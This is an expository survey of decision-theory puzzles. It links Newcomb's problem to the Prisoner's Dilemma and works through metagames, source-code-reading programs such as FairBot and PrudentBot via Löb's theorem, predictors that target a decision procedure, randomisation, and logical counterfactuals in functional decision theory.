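In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) had already called the Prisoner's Dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem, since it gives both players the payoffs of Newcomb's chooser. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) maintained that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are side-by-side Newcomb problems. Lewis accepted that if you think the other prisoner's choice tells you nothing about your own, every theory recommends taking the $1,000. He was still willing to call this case a version of Newcomb's problem, although it poses no puzzle.

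The equivalence leaves open which choice is rational. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers usually find the million has the same reason to cooperate with a sufficiently similar prisoner. Lewis, a two-boxer, would have taken the $1,000 from the transparent box even if he were certain that the other prisoner would choose as he did.

### When both players follow conditional rules

Lewis's prisoners can't see each other's choices. Suppose they could, and each followed a rule for responding to the other's move. One such rule, tit-for-tat, copies the other player's move and corresponds to the matching strategy in the transparent-box problem. Another rule, which corresponds to mismatch, does the opposite of the other player's move.

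If both players follow tit-for-tat, each copying the other's move, their rules are consistent with both cooperating and with both defecting. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves is consistent with both rules. The same two difficulties arise when a predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice. Stipulating a different prediction rule could remove them in the earlier problem, but here each player is free to choose their own rule.

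### Nigel Howard's metagames

The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided the circle by putting the players' rules in order, and he called the resulting games metagames. A first-level metagame is the game that would exist if one player knew the other's strategy and chose a rule for answering it. In a second-level metagame, the other player chooses a rule for answering that rule. Marinoff's *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the whole construction.

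Ann and Ben each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Ann has four possible rules for answering Ben's move. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

| Ann's rule | Ben cooperates | Ben defects | Ben's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Cooperate |
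| Opposite | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | Defect |
| Always defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Defect |

Tit-for-tat is the only rule that makes cooperation Ben's best reply. But if Ben simply chooses a move and has settled on cooperating, Ann can get 3 instead of 2 by switching from tit-for-tat to "always defect." An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player would gain by changing alone. In the only equilibrium of this first-level game, Ann chooses "always defect" and Ben defects.

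At the second level, Ben can make his move depend on Ann's rule. He has two moves against each of her four rules, so he has 2⁴ = 16 rules. Four letters describe each one. For example, DCDD means Ben defects if Ann always cooperates, cooperates if she plays tit-for-tat, and defects against her other two rules. The full game has 4 × 16 = 64 cells, but each repeats one of the eight pairs of payoffs above.

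We can find the equilibria by checking Ann's rules one at a time. In an equilibrium, Ben's rule must give his best reply to the rule Ann actually uses, or he would change it.

- If Ann always cooperates, Ben defects and she gets 0. She could get at least 1 by always defecting, so this isn't an equilibrium.
- If Ann plays the opposite of Ben's move, Ben again defects and she gets 0. She would switch for the same reason.
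- If Ann plays tit-for-tat, Ben cooperates and she gets 2. She could do better only by getting 3, which requires Ben to cooperate with "opposite" or "always defect." Ben's rule must therefore defect against both. It can do anything against "always cooperate," which never pays Ann more than 2. This gives two equilibria, with Ben playing DCDD or CCDD.
- If Ann always defects, Ben defects and she gets 1. She would switch if Ben cooperated with any of her other rules, so he must defect against all of them. This gives one equilibrium, with Ben playing DDDD.

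| Ben's rule | Ann always cooperates | Ann plays tit-for-tat | Ann plays opposite | Ann always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCDD | 0, 3 | **2, 2** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| CCDD | 2, 2 | **2, 2** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| DDDD | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | **1, 1** |

The bold cells are the three equilibria. The two cooperative equilibria depend on Ann playing tit-for-tat and on Ben refusing to cooperate if she switches to a rule that would exploit him.

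There is also an argument for expecting one of the cooperative equilibria. Whatever rule Ann uses, DCDD gives Ben at least as much as any other rule would. If Ann expects him to use it, she gets 2 from tit-for-tat, 1 from always defecting, and 0 from the other two rules. So two players who care only about their own payoffs end up cooperating. Marinoff reaches the same result with payoffs of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which rank the outcomes the same way.

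But the prisoners in the original game can't carry out these rules, because tit-for-tat requires Ann to know Ben's move and DCDD requires Ben to know Ann's rule. Marinoff describes tit-for-tat as doing what one *expects* the other player to do. If Ann wrongly expects Ben to cooperate, she cooperates and he gets 3 by defecting. Marinoff adds that teaching people about metagames might not make them cooperate, since someone who learns that the argument persuades others may decide to take advantage of them. Marinoff suggests testing this by giving different lectures to groups of paired players, but doesn't report having done so.

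Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, called his solution "descriptive, not normative." In it, cooperation is a stable outcome among players who can foresee each other's rules, but this does not imply that a prisoner who lacks that foresight should cooperate.

### Brams's leader and follower

Brams tried to supply the missing prediction by treating one player as a leader and the other as a follower who predicts the leader's move. Suppose Ben leads, and Ann cooperates if she predicts that he will and defects otherwise. Let p be the probability that her prediction is correct.

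Ben's average if he cooperates = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Ben's average if he defects = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

Cooperating gives Ben more points on average when 2p > 3 − 2p, so p must exceed 3/4. This threshold is higher than the 0.5005 for Lewis's payoffs because the extra point for defecting is large compared with what Ben gains from Ann's cooperation.

Brams combined this with a reformulation of Newcomb's problem that he credited to John Ferejohn. The usual table has one column for each prediction, and two-boxing pays more in both. Ferejohn's table has one column for a correct prediction and another for an incorrect one.

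| | Prediction correct | Prediction incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither choice is now better in both columns, so the dominance argument no longer applies, and the agent can compare averages. The new table will not persuade a causal decision theorist, because whether a given forecast is correct depends on what the agent does, so each column compares a full box with an empty one.

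Brams also has to explain why Ann would copy her prediction. If she expects Ben to cooperate, she gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, and she also does better by defecting if she expects him to defect. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (2017), Brams and Kilgour later studied games in which one player predicts the other's choice and then chooses the best reply. They found eight kinds of two-player game in which a sufficiently accurate predictor can bring about a cooperative outcome that would otherwise be unstable. They excluded the Prisoner's Dilemma because the predictor does best by defecting, whatever the prediction is.

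Ben therefore needs some foresight too. Suppose Ann predicts his move perfectly, and he correctly foresees with probability r whether she will play tit-for-tat or always defect. He cooperates if he expects tit-for-tat and defects otherwise. Tit-for-tat earns Ann 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r on average, while always defecting earns her r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r, so she prefers tit-for-tat when r is above 2/3. This is Nigel Howard's second-level game again, except that Ben's forecast can be wrong.

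In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams conceded that it may be unreasonable to assume both sides have such abilities, but he thought the assumption quite reasonable for the superpowers in an arms race, given their intelligence services and reconnaissance satellites. But satellites mostly show what a rival has already built, which is closer to seeing a move than to predicting it. Marinoff sees no reliable way to work out how well prisoners who meet only once can predict each other. Both of Brams's probabilities are extra assumptions with no basis in the original game.

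### Players that can read each other's code

If the players are computer programs, each can receive the other's source code before choosing. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) describes an imaginary tournament based on this idea, which he credited to the economist Ken Binmore. (He is not the Howard who invented metagames.) The programs never recognise each other as individuals and play each opponent only once, so they can't reward or punish earlier behaviour.

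If two programs each try to simulate the other before deciding what to do, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. J. V. Howard's program, MIRROR, avoids this by comparing text. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

MIRROR has to recognise its own code without containing a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solves this with a program made of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program has exactly this form.

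Suppose ten programs each play the nine others once, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Five are copies of MIRROR and five always defect. Each defector gets 1 point in every game, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 points against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of MIRROR are an example, because MIRROR defects against any program that isn't identical to it, and a player who switched would get at most 1. But two programs that always defect are also in program equilibrium, so being able to read code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

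Matching the text exactly is also fragile. Adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. J. V. Howard compared this to groups of people who cooperate among themselves but not with others who differ in tiny ways.

He also described TAT-FOR-TAT, a program for a fast computer that simulates a slower opponent and makes the same move. Whoever writes the slower program faces Newcomb's problem, since cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. In the number-writing game, the slower player profited because the faster one always chose the best reply to the slower player's move. TAT-FOR-TAT can't be exploited this way because it copies its opponent's move.

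### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program could cooperate with more opponents if it looked for a proof of what its opponent will do, instead of comparing code or running a simulation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study one such program, called FairBot. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

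If everything PA proves is true, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

It is less obvious what happens when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as they do for two players following tit-for-tat. The logician Martin Löb's theorem settles the matter:

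If PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ is true," then PA proves φ.

By the theorem, PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that PA can prove.

Löb's theorem has a short proof using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ is true," and add "φ is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that PA doesn't prove φ. If PA doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to PA creates a contradiction, PA proves φ.

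To apply Löb's theorem to two identical FairBots, let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot."

1. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it.
2. The opponent is also FairBot, so if PA proves φ, then φ is true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, so PA can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
5. Both programs find a proof of φ, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev, whose proof-searching agents appeared in connection with Agent Simulates Predictor, first proved this. The programs don't have to be identical, and Barasz and colleagues give a version for two separately written FairBots. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second," let B be "the second cooperates with the first," and write □ for "PA proves that."

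1. PA proves both □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs' code.
2. It follows that (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B," so both cooperate.

FairBot avoids the fragility of MIRROR because two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and, in many cases, can even use different systems of axioms. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. They get 2 each, and a player that replaced its FairBot with a program that defects against FairBot would get only 1.

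The result depends on FairBot needing a proof before it cooperates. Consider a program that defects if PA proves that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Let φ now be "this program defects against its copy." The same five steps show that PA proves φ, so both copies defect. Both kinds of program match the move they can prove their opponent will make, and by Löb's theorem two copies make whichever move requires a proof.

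A practical version of FairBot searches only for proofs up to some length N and defects if it finds none. Barasz and colleagues note that two such programs still cooperate with each other if N is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* develops such a theorem.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody. It gets 2 points when it could safely have taken 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

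- its opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot; and
- its opponent will defect against DefectBot.

PrudentBot searches for the first proof in PA and for the second in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second, because it cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and gets 3. FairBot passes both, but proving that it passes the second requires the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. The extra axiom rules this out by assuming that PA is consistent, which PA itself can't prove.

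FairBot passes the second test, so PrudentBot cooperates with it if PA proves that FairBot will cooperate with PrudentBot. FairBot likewise cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot will. The same two implications hold between two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

The table shows what the program in each row earns. CliqueBot is Barasz and colleagues' name for MIRROR.

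| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward another program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only what PA proves about the opponent's move against it. If FairBot provably cooperated with such a program, the program could not distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and would have to treat them alike.

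Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer the worry that defecting against a program that always cooperates is unkind. A person with a cold plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. The person has no reason to repay it by infecting their friends, because the virus would behave the same way whatever the person did.

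PrudentBot's lead in the table depends on the opponents it meets. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1. No program does best against every opponent, since somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except yours. Barasz and colleagues don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. They also stress that reliable exchange of source code is an artificial assumption, and that finding the necessary proofs might take impractically long.

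### Searching for both proofs at once

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate if they find the right proofs and otherwise defect. In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), transhumanist_atom_understander objected to this "otherwise." Searching for a proof of cooperation cannot alone establish that no proof exists, so to defect against DefectBot, a program has to stop searching at some arbitrary proof length.

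The proposed alternative is for the program to search for proofs of two statements at once, "I should cooperate" and "I should defect," and act on whichever it proves first. Defecting would then require a proof too. The difficulty is deciding what the two statements should say.

In the November attempt, "I should cooperate" meant that a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists, and "I should defect" meant that the program itself cooperates. The program therefore cooperates if it proves that such a proof exists before it proves its own cooperation. It cooperates with CooperateBot and with its own copy. It would defect if it proved its own cooperation first, but that could happen only if PA were inconsistent. In practice, it either cooperates or runs forever, and it runs forever against DefectBot. The post reports this as a dead end because the new design was supposed to remove this feature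 of FairBot.

Five days later, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, gave a rule that does defect:

- cooperate on proving "there is a proof that you cooperate";
- defect on proving "the proof of your defection comes before the proof of mine."

"Order" here means the order in which the program lists PA's proofs. With this rule, the program cooperates with its own copy and defects against DefectBot by finding a proof, without needing a cut-off. Like FairBot, it has the fault of cooperating with CooperateBot, so it doesn't replace PrudentBot. It can still run forever if it proves neither statement.

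The December post describes another flaw in the older design. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and programs such as FairBot would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot. A simultaneous search doesn't have this built-in preference for cooperation. In an inconsistent system, its move would depend on which proof it found first.

The new conditions came from trial and error, using a decision procedure for a logic about the order of proofs. transhumanist_atom_understander has no independent rationale for them. The decision procedure ran out of time on the case of two copies of the new program, but the AI model Claude found a lemma that made it possible to complete the proof with Löb's theorem.

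### A predictor whose rule is fixed

Barasz and colleagues describe the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. But a Newcomb predictor is simpler to deal with than any of these players, because the problem stipulates how it will respond. Ann would like to abandon tit-for-tat once she expects Ben to cooperate, so Ben has to deter her. The predictor in the opaque-box problem acts on its forecast of the agent's choice and has no reason to do otherwise, so the agent doesn't need to deter it. Nor could the agent deter it, because the predictor has nothing to lose.

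This also means that an agent can't use a conditional strategy to bargain for better terms. In the number-writing game, refusing unequal splits can help an agent because the opponent may adjust. But if the predictor's rule is fixed, the agent can only find the strategy that earns the most under that rule.

PrudentBot's question about third parties is still useful if the agent doesn't know the predictor's rule. The agent could ask whether the predictor would fill the box for somebody who always two-boxes. If it would, the box may be full regardless of the agent's choice, and the agent may gain nothing by leaving the $1,000. Newcomb's predictor passes this test because it would leave the box empty for such a person.

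The outcome can also depend on what the predictor does when it finds no proof. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor can search every proof in PA. If it fills the box only when PA proves that the agent will one-box, a matching agent is in the same position as FairBot playing itself. PA proves that if one-boxing is provable in PA, the box will be full and the agent will one-box. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent one-boxes, and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the predictor instead fills the box unless PA proves that the agent will two-box, the same argument gives a proof of two-boxing, and the agent gets $1,000.

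A mismatching agent does the opposite of whatever a proof would require, so PA can't prove either choice if it is consistent. If the predictor fills the box only when it finds a proof of one-boxing, the agent finds an empty box and gets nothing. If the predictor leaves the box empty only when it finds a proof of two-boxing, the agent finds a full box and gets $1,001,000. These are the payoffs of the full-box rule and the empty-box rule, respectively, with a perfect predictor.

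## Are there predictors against which a conditional strategy must lose?

Each of the four strategies loses against some predictor. If the predictor can fill the box for any combination of strategies, 8 of the 16 possible prediction rules leave it empty for match, and the same number leave it empty for always one-boxing. An agent that knows the rule can often switch to a strategy that earns more, but switching may not help if the predictor targets the procedure by which the agent picks its strategy. Agents also have difficulty if they choose at random, or if they can't work out what the predictor would have done had they chosen differently.

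### Predictors that target a decision procedure

The crudest predictor of this kind checks which theory the agent follows. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post about timeless decision theory (TDT), describes one that leaves the opaque box empty for TDT agents and puts $1,000,000 in it for everybody else. A TDT agent can't get more than $1,000, whatever it does.

The post's author considers that case unfair and offers a subtler one. Before the player arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem. The predictor fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes two. It tells the player about this procedure, but not what the simulated agent did.

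A TDT agent concludes that the simulated agent will make the same choice it does. Taking both boxes would therefore leave it with $1,000, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that follows any other theory can reconstruct this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The gap grows with the amount in the transparent box. If that box held $900,000, the TDT agent would still take only the opaque box, while the others would leave with $1,900,000.

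The anti-Newcomb problem does the same to UDT. A UDT agent assumes that every copy of its source code makes the same choice it does. Here the predictor simulates a UDT agent instead of the player, so a UDT player one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT player two-boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the real player could rewrite itself but the simulated one could not, it would do better to become a two-boxer, because the predictor has simulated the old program. Yet UDT and TDT are supposed to make such rewriting unnecessary.

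The trick works against any procedure X that always gives the same answer to the same problem. Suppose the predictor simulates an agent running X.

| What X recommends | A player running X gets | Any other one-boxer gets | Any other two-boxer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If X recommends one-boxing, a player running X earns $1,000,000, but somebody with a different procedure can earn $1,000 more. If X recommends two-boxing, a player running X earns only $1,000, but nobody earns more because everybody's box is empty. Judging an agent against the best-paid agent of any kind gives an odd result here, because a player running X fails the test only when it earns the larger amount.

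One proposed solution is to ask what a programmer should build. If the predictor will simulate X regardless of what the player runs, the player's code can't affect the box, so the programmer should build a two-boxer. If we define the correct decision theory as the one such a programmer would install, then the correct theory two-boxes against a predictor that simulates the correct theory, and earns $1,000. One objection is that the agent has missed out on a million dollars, because the box would have been full if the correct theory had recommended one-boxing.

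An agent might instead avoid losing by differing slightly from the simulated one. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, identical except for a code comment giving the program's name. The predictor announces that it simulated Alice. Alice finds that the simulated code matches its own exactly, so it one-boxes. Bob finds a difference, infers that it isn't the simulated agent, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

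This protects Bob only until the predictor simulates him. The predictor could also reveal only that the simulated agent follows TDT, in which case Bob couldn't rule out being that agent. Another risk is that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that treat a stray comment as making their choices independent might stop cooperating with near copies, as MIRROR does. One commenter thought a program could tell the two situations apart, because Alice and Bob's positions are symmetrical in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each faces a near copy, but not in the box problem, where Alice faces an exact copy and Bob faces a near one.

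### Are these fair tests?

Someone can invent a predictor that rewards or punishes any way of choosing, so an agent's earnings against such predictors may tell us little about how well it chooses. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky discussed an agent that picks whichever option comes first alphabetically. The agent would get rich if someone paid agents for choosing this way, but alphabetical order would still be a poor guide to action.

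Yudkowsky therefore counted a problem as fair only if the payoff depends on what the agent chooses and is predicted to choose, not on how it reaches the choice. The argument for this restriction is that an agent that does badly on a fair problem would have earned more by choosing differently, so its choice is at fault. On an unfair problem, such as the one that penalises agents for using TDT, no choice would have helped.

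Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because a CDT agent that one-boxed would find the million. Causal decision theorists can object that the definition favours Yudkowsky's theory, TDT. They have long complained that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and a TDT agent could say the same of a predictor that simulates TDT agents. CDT is the best theory for problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent actually does. Yudkowsky also counts problems as fair when the payoff depends on predictions, and he designed TDT for this wider class. If each side calls a problem fair when its own theory does well on it, we can't use fairness to decide which theory is better.

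The restriction may not even protect TDT. *Problematic Problems for TDT* argues that the simulation problem is fair by Yudkowsky's definition, since two players who make the same choice get the same payoff whatever theory they follow. Some commenters disagreed, arguing that a TDT agent faces a different problem from everyone else because every other player knows that it isn't the simulated agent. Requiring all players to have the same information would exclude this case and keep Newcomb's problem, but a critic could reasonably ask whether anyone would have added that condition if TDT had done well.

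A commenter also described a version that treats CDT and TDT alike. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, then fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. So an agent's average winnings depend on what both theories recommend.

| | The other theory recommends one-boxing | The other theory recommends two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Your theory recommends one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
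| Your theory recommends two-boxing | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing, so CDT agents average $501,000 and TDT agents $500,000. But TDT agents wouldn't gain if their theory recommended two-boxing too, because both groups would then get $1,000. CDT agents earn more than TDT agents but less than they could, since they would get $1,000,000 if CDT also recommended one-boxing. Whatever the other theory recommends, a theory raises its agents' average by $499,000 if it recommends one-boxing. The CDT agents finish $1,000 ahead only because TDT agents one-box, which fills the box half the time.

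Schwarz's Procreation case raises the fairness question outside Newcomb's problem. Somebody is deciding whether to have children, knowing children would make their life miserable. They believe their father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and they would rather live miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, they might never have been born, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and lives more happily.

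In a reply that appears in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, FDT defender Heighn calls this comparison unfair because it stipulates that the father follows FDT. The father plays the same part as the simulated TDT agent. If each father followed his child's theory, the CDT agent's father would probably have remained childless too, and there would be no CDT agent to compare.

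### Agents that choose at random

Randomising gives an agent some protection against a predictor that targets its procedure. *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a game with ten closed, numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the player may take only one box. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie.

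A TDT agent that always picked the same box would never find the money. Its best policy is to pick each of the ten boxes with equal probability. The tie puts the money in box 1, and the agent averages $100,000. It can't do better, because the least likely of ten boxes can't have a probability above one in ten. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and get $1,000,000.

In Newcomb's problem itself, the value of randomising depends on how the predictor treats it. Suppose an agent facing the opaque box tosses a fair coin, taking one box on heads and both on tails. The predictor knows the odds but can't foresee the toss. If it fills the box half the time, independently of the coin, the agent averages

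0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500

Nozick stipulates that a randomiser finds the box empty. An agent who tosses a coin then gets nothing when it takes one box and $1,000 when it takes both, for an average of $500, which is less than the $1,000 a reliable two-boxer gets. A predictor that filled the box for anyone at least as likely to take one box as two would give the coin-tosser an average of $1,000,500.

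Neal considers Nozick's stipulation unmotivated, since people commonly randomise in games. He sees it as no less arbitrary than leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. Neal also discusses Scott Aaronson's suggestion that the predictor fill the box with probability p for an agent that one-boxes with probability p. This keeps the original conflict, because EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT p = 0. But the forecast is correct with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only one half if the agent flips a fair coin.

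Randomising can also reveal the forecast to the agent. In Neal's example, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly, so it forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time. A participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the box is full, just as if they could see inside, so both CDT and EDT favour taking both boxes. But a participant who always followed that reasoning wouldn't belong in the first group, and a predictor who understood this would leave the box empty.

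Neal, by contrast, concludes that a participant may do best by choosing at random if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations of the participant's thoughts to improve its forecast. Neal assumes that each simulation would be conscious and would feel just like being the real participant, so nobody making the choice could tell whether they were the participant or a simulation.

A simple model, separate from Neal's own analysis, shows how this can happen. Suppose each simulation gets the choice wrong 10% of the time, and the predictor fills the box if most of the simulations one-box. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and its random choices are independent in each simulation and in reality. Each simulation therefore one-boxes with probability

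0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

| Number of simulations | Average if p = 1 | Average if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000 | $740,200 |
| 3 | $972,000 | about $832,600 |
| 101 | about $1,000,000 | about $1,000,200 |

With one or three simulations, the agent should always one-box, because any randomising noticeably lowers its chance of a full box. With 101 simulations, if the agent one-boxes 80% of the time, about 75 simulations should one-box. The chance that most of them don't is below one in a million, so the agent can take the extra $1,000 a fifth of the time at almost no risk. The predictor can prevent this by filling the box with a probability equal to the share of simulations that one-box. Always one-boxing is then best again, but it earns only $900,000 because the simulations' errors no longer cancel out.

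The advantage also disappears if all the simulations make the same supposedly random choice. Neal gives the example of someone who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. They may not know the answer until they do the sum, but an accurate simulation would get the same result.

### Supposing that a program gave a different output

An agent can compare strategies easily if it already knows how the predictor responds to each one. Otherwise, it has to work out what the predictor would have done if the agent had chosen differently. This is hard to make sense of if the agent is a deterministic program, because its output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program returns "one-box," then supposing that it returns "two-box" means supposing something mathematically false.

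transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, tells a story about a customer who sues a robot pizzeria for breaking its promise to take the shortest route. The delivery took an hour, and the customer says that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot says that it would have taken six hours. If the robot is deterministic, it was logically impossible for it to take the other route. In standard logic, anything follows from an impossibility, so "if the robot had taken that route, the pizza would have arrived in 15 minutes" and the robot's own claim would both be true.

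FDT needs a way to tell such statements apart, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge is an open problem. Their formula requires a graph showing how a change in one logical fact would affect everything else. Researchers have methods for learning causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure the same framework can handle logical dependence.

*A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, October 2026) argues that nobody can fill this gap. Its target is FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares defined it, not TDT or UDT. The argument starts from a consistent mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that can prove what a program returns whenever the program returns something. Suppose the agent's program returns "one-box." Adding the assumption that it returns "two-box" makes the theory inconsistent, so the theory then proves both that the predictor fills the box and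 that the predictor leaves it empty. Ordinary logical implication therefore cannot fill the gap.

FDT therefore needs some other account of what would follow if the program's output were different. jessicata thinks that finding one isn't a well-posed problem. On this view, suppositions that contradict what a program does have no adequate formal meaning, so FDT, which depends on them, has no adequate definition. Yudkowsky and Soares called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical," while jessicata considers it both difficult and philosophical.

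Supporters of these theories had expressed similar doubts. Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something other than its real output, and how that failure would affect other algorithms, but they weren't sure the question was meaningful. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, wrote that a full specification of FDT would need theories of both logical counterfactuals and when two algorithms are similar. The case of Alice and Bob shows why similarity matters, because we have to decide whether a copy with a different comment is the same program before we ask what would happen if "this program" returned something else.

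Kocurek had earlier defended a more hopeful view in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, despite favouring CDT. Kocurek argues that the problem arises only for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs and would remain certain while supposing a different output. Most people don't know their own algorithm, so they can read "if my algorithm recommended two-boxing" as "if I had the kind of algorithm that recommends two-boxing." That situation is possible, since people could have had different algorithms, and Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough to get FDT's usual recommendations.

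Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar move. An agent can't just imagine running a different function, because it would also have to imagine that every predictor of the original function forecast different behavior from that function. This matters most if the prediction comes from a separate copy. If I had a different algorithm, a predictor who examined me would probably have noticed, but a copy made last year might still be running the old one.

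Kocurek accepts that an artificial agent with access to its source code may have to reason about real impossibilities. Schwarz raises the worry that such reasoning breaks the rules of probability. An agent that supposes a statement A is both true and false seems to have to give probability 1 to both A and not-A, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers by distinguishing the agent's use of "not" from the theorist's. Under an impossible supposition, the agent may use "not" in an unusual way, so it can be certain of both "A" and "not A". The theorist keeps the ordinary meaning and can still describe the agent's beliefs with consistent probabilities.

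This answers the objection that any such reasoning must be incoherent, but the agent still doesn't know which consequences to expect. Kocurek proposes that the agent consider alternative interpretations of its words that would make the impossible statement true, and check what else is true under them. There are many such interpretations, and Kocurek acknowledges that which ones are reasonable depends on the context. An agent facing a predictor needs to know which ones are reasonable, because the box might be full under one interpretation and empty under another.

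The gap matters less in the standard Newcomb problem, where the agent's decision rule can physically cause both the forecast and the choice. Logical dependence matters more in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, where neither twin's decision rule physically causes the other's. MacDermott and colleagues think we can often imagine what would happen if every copy of a program behaved differently, but they also think nobody has explained how to discover this by observation and experiment.

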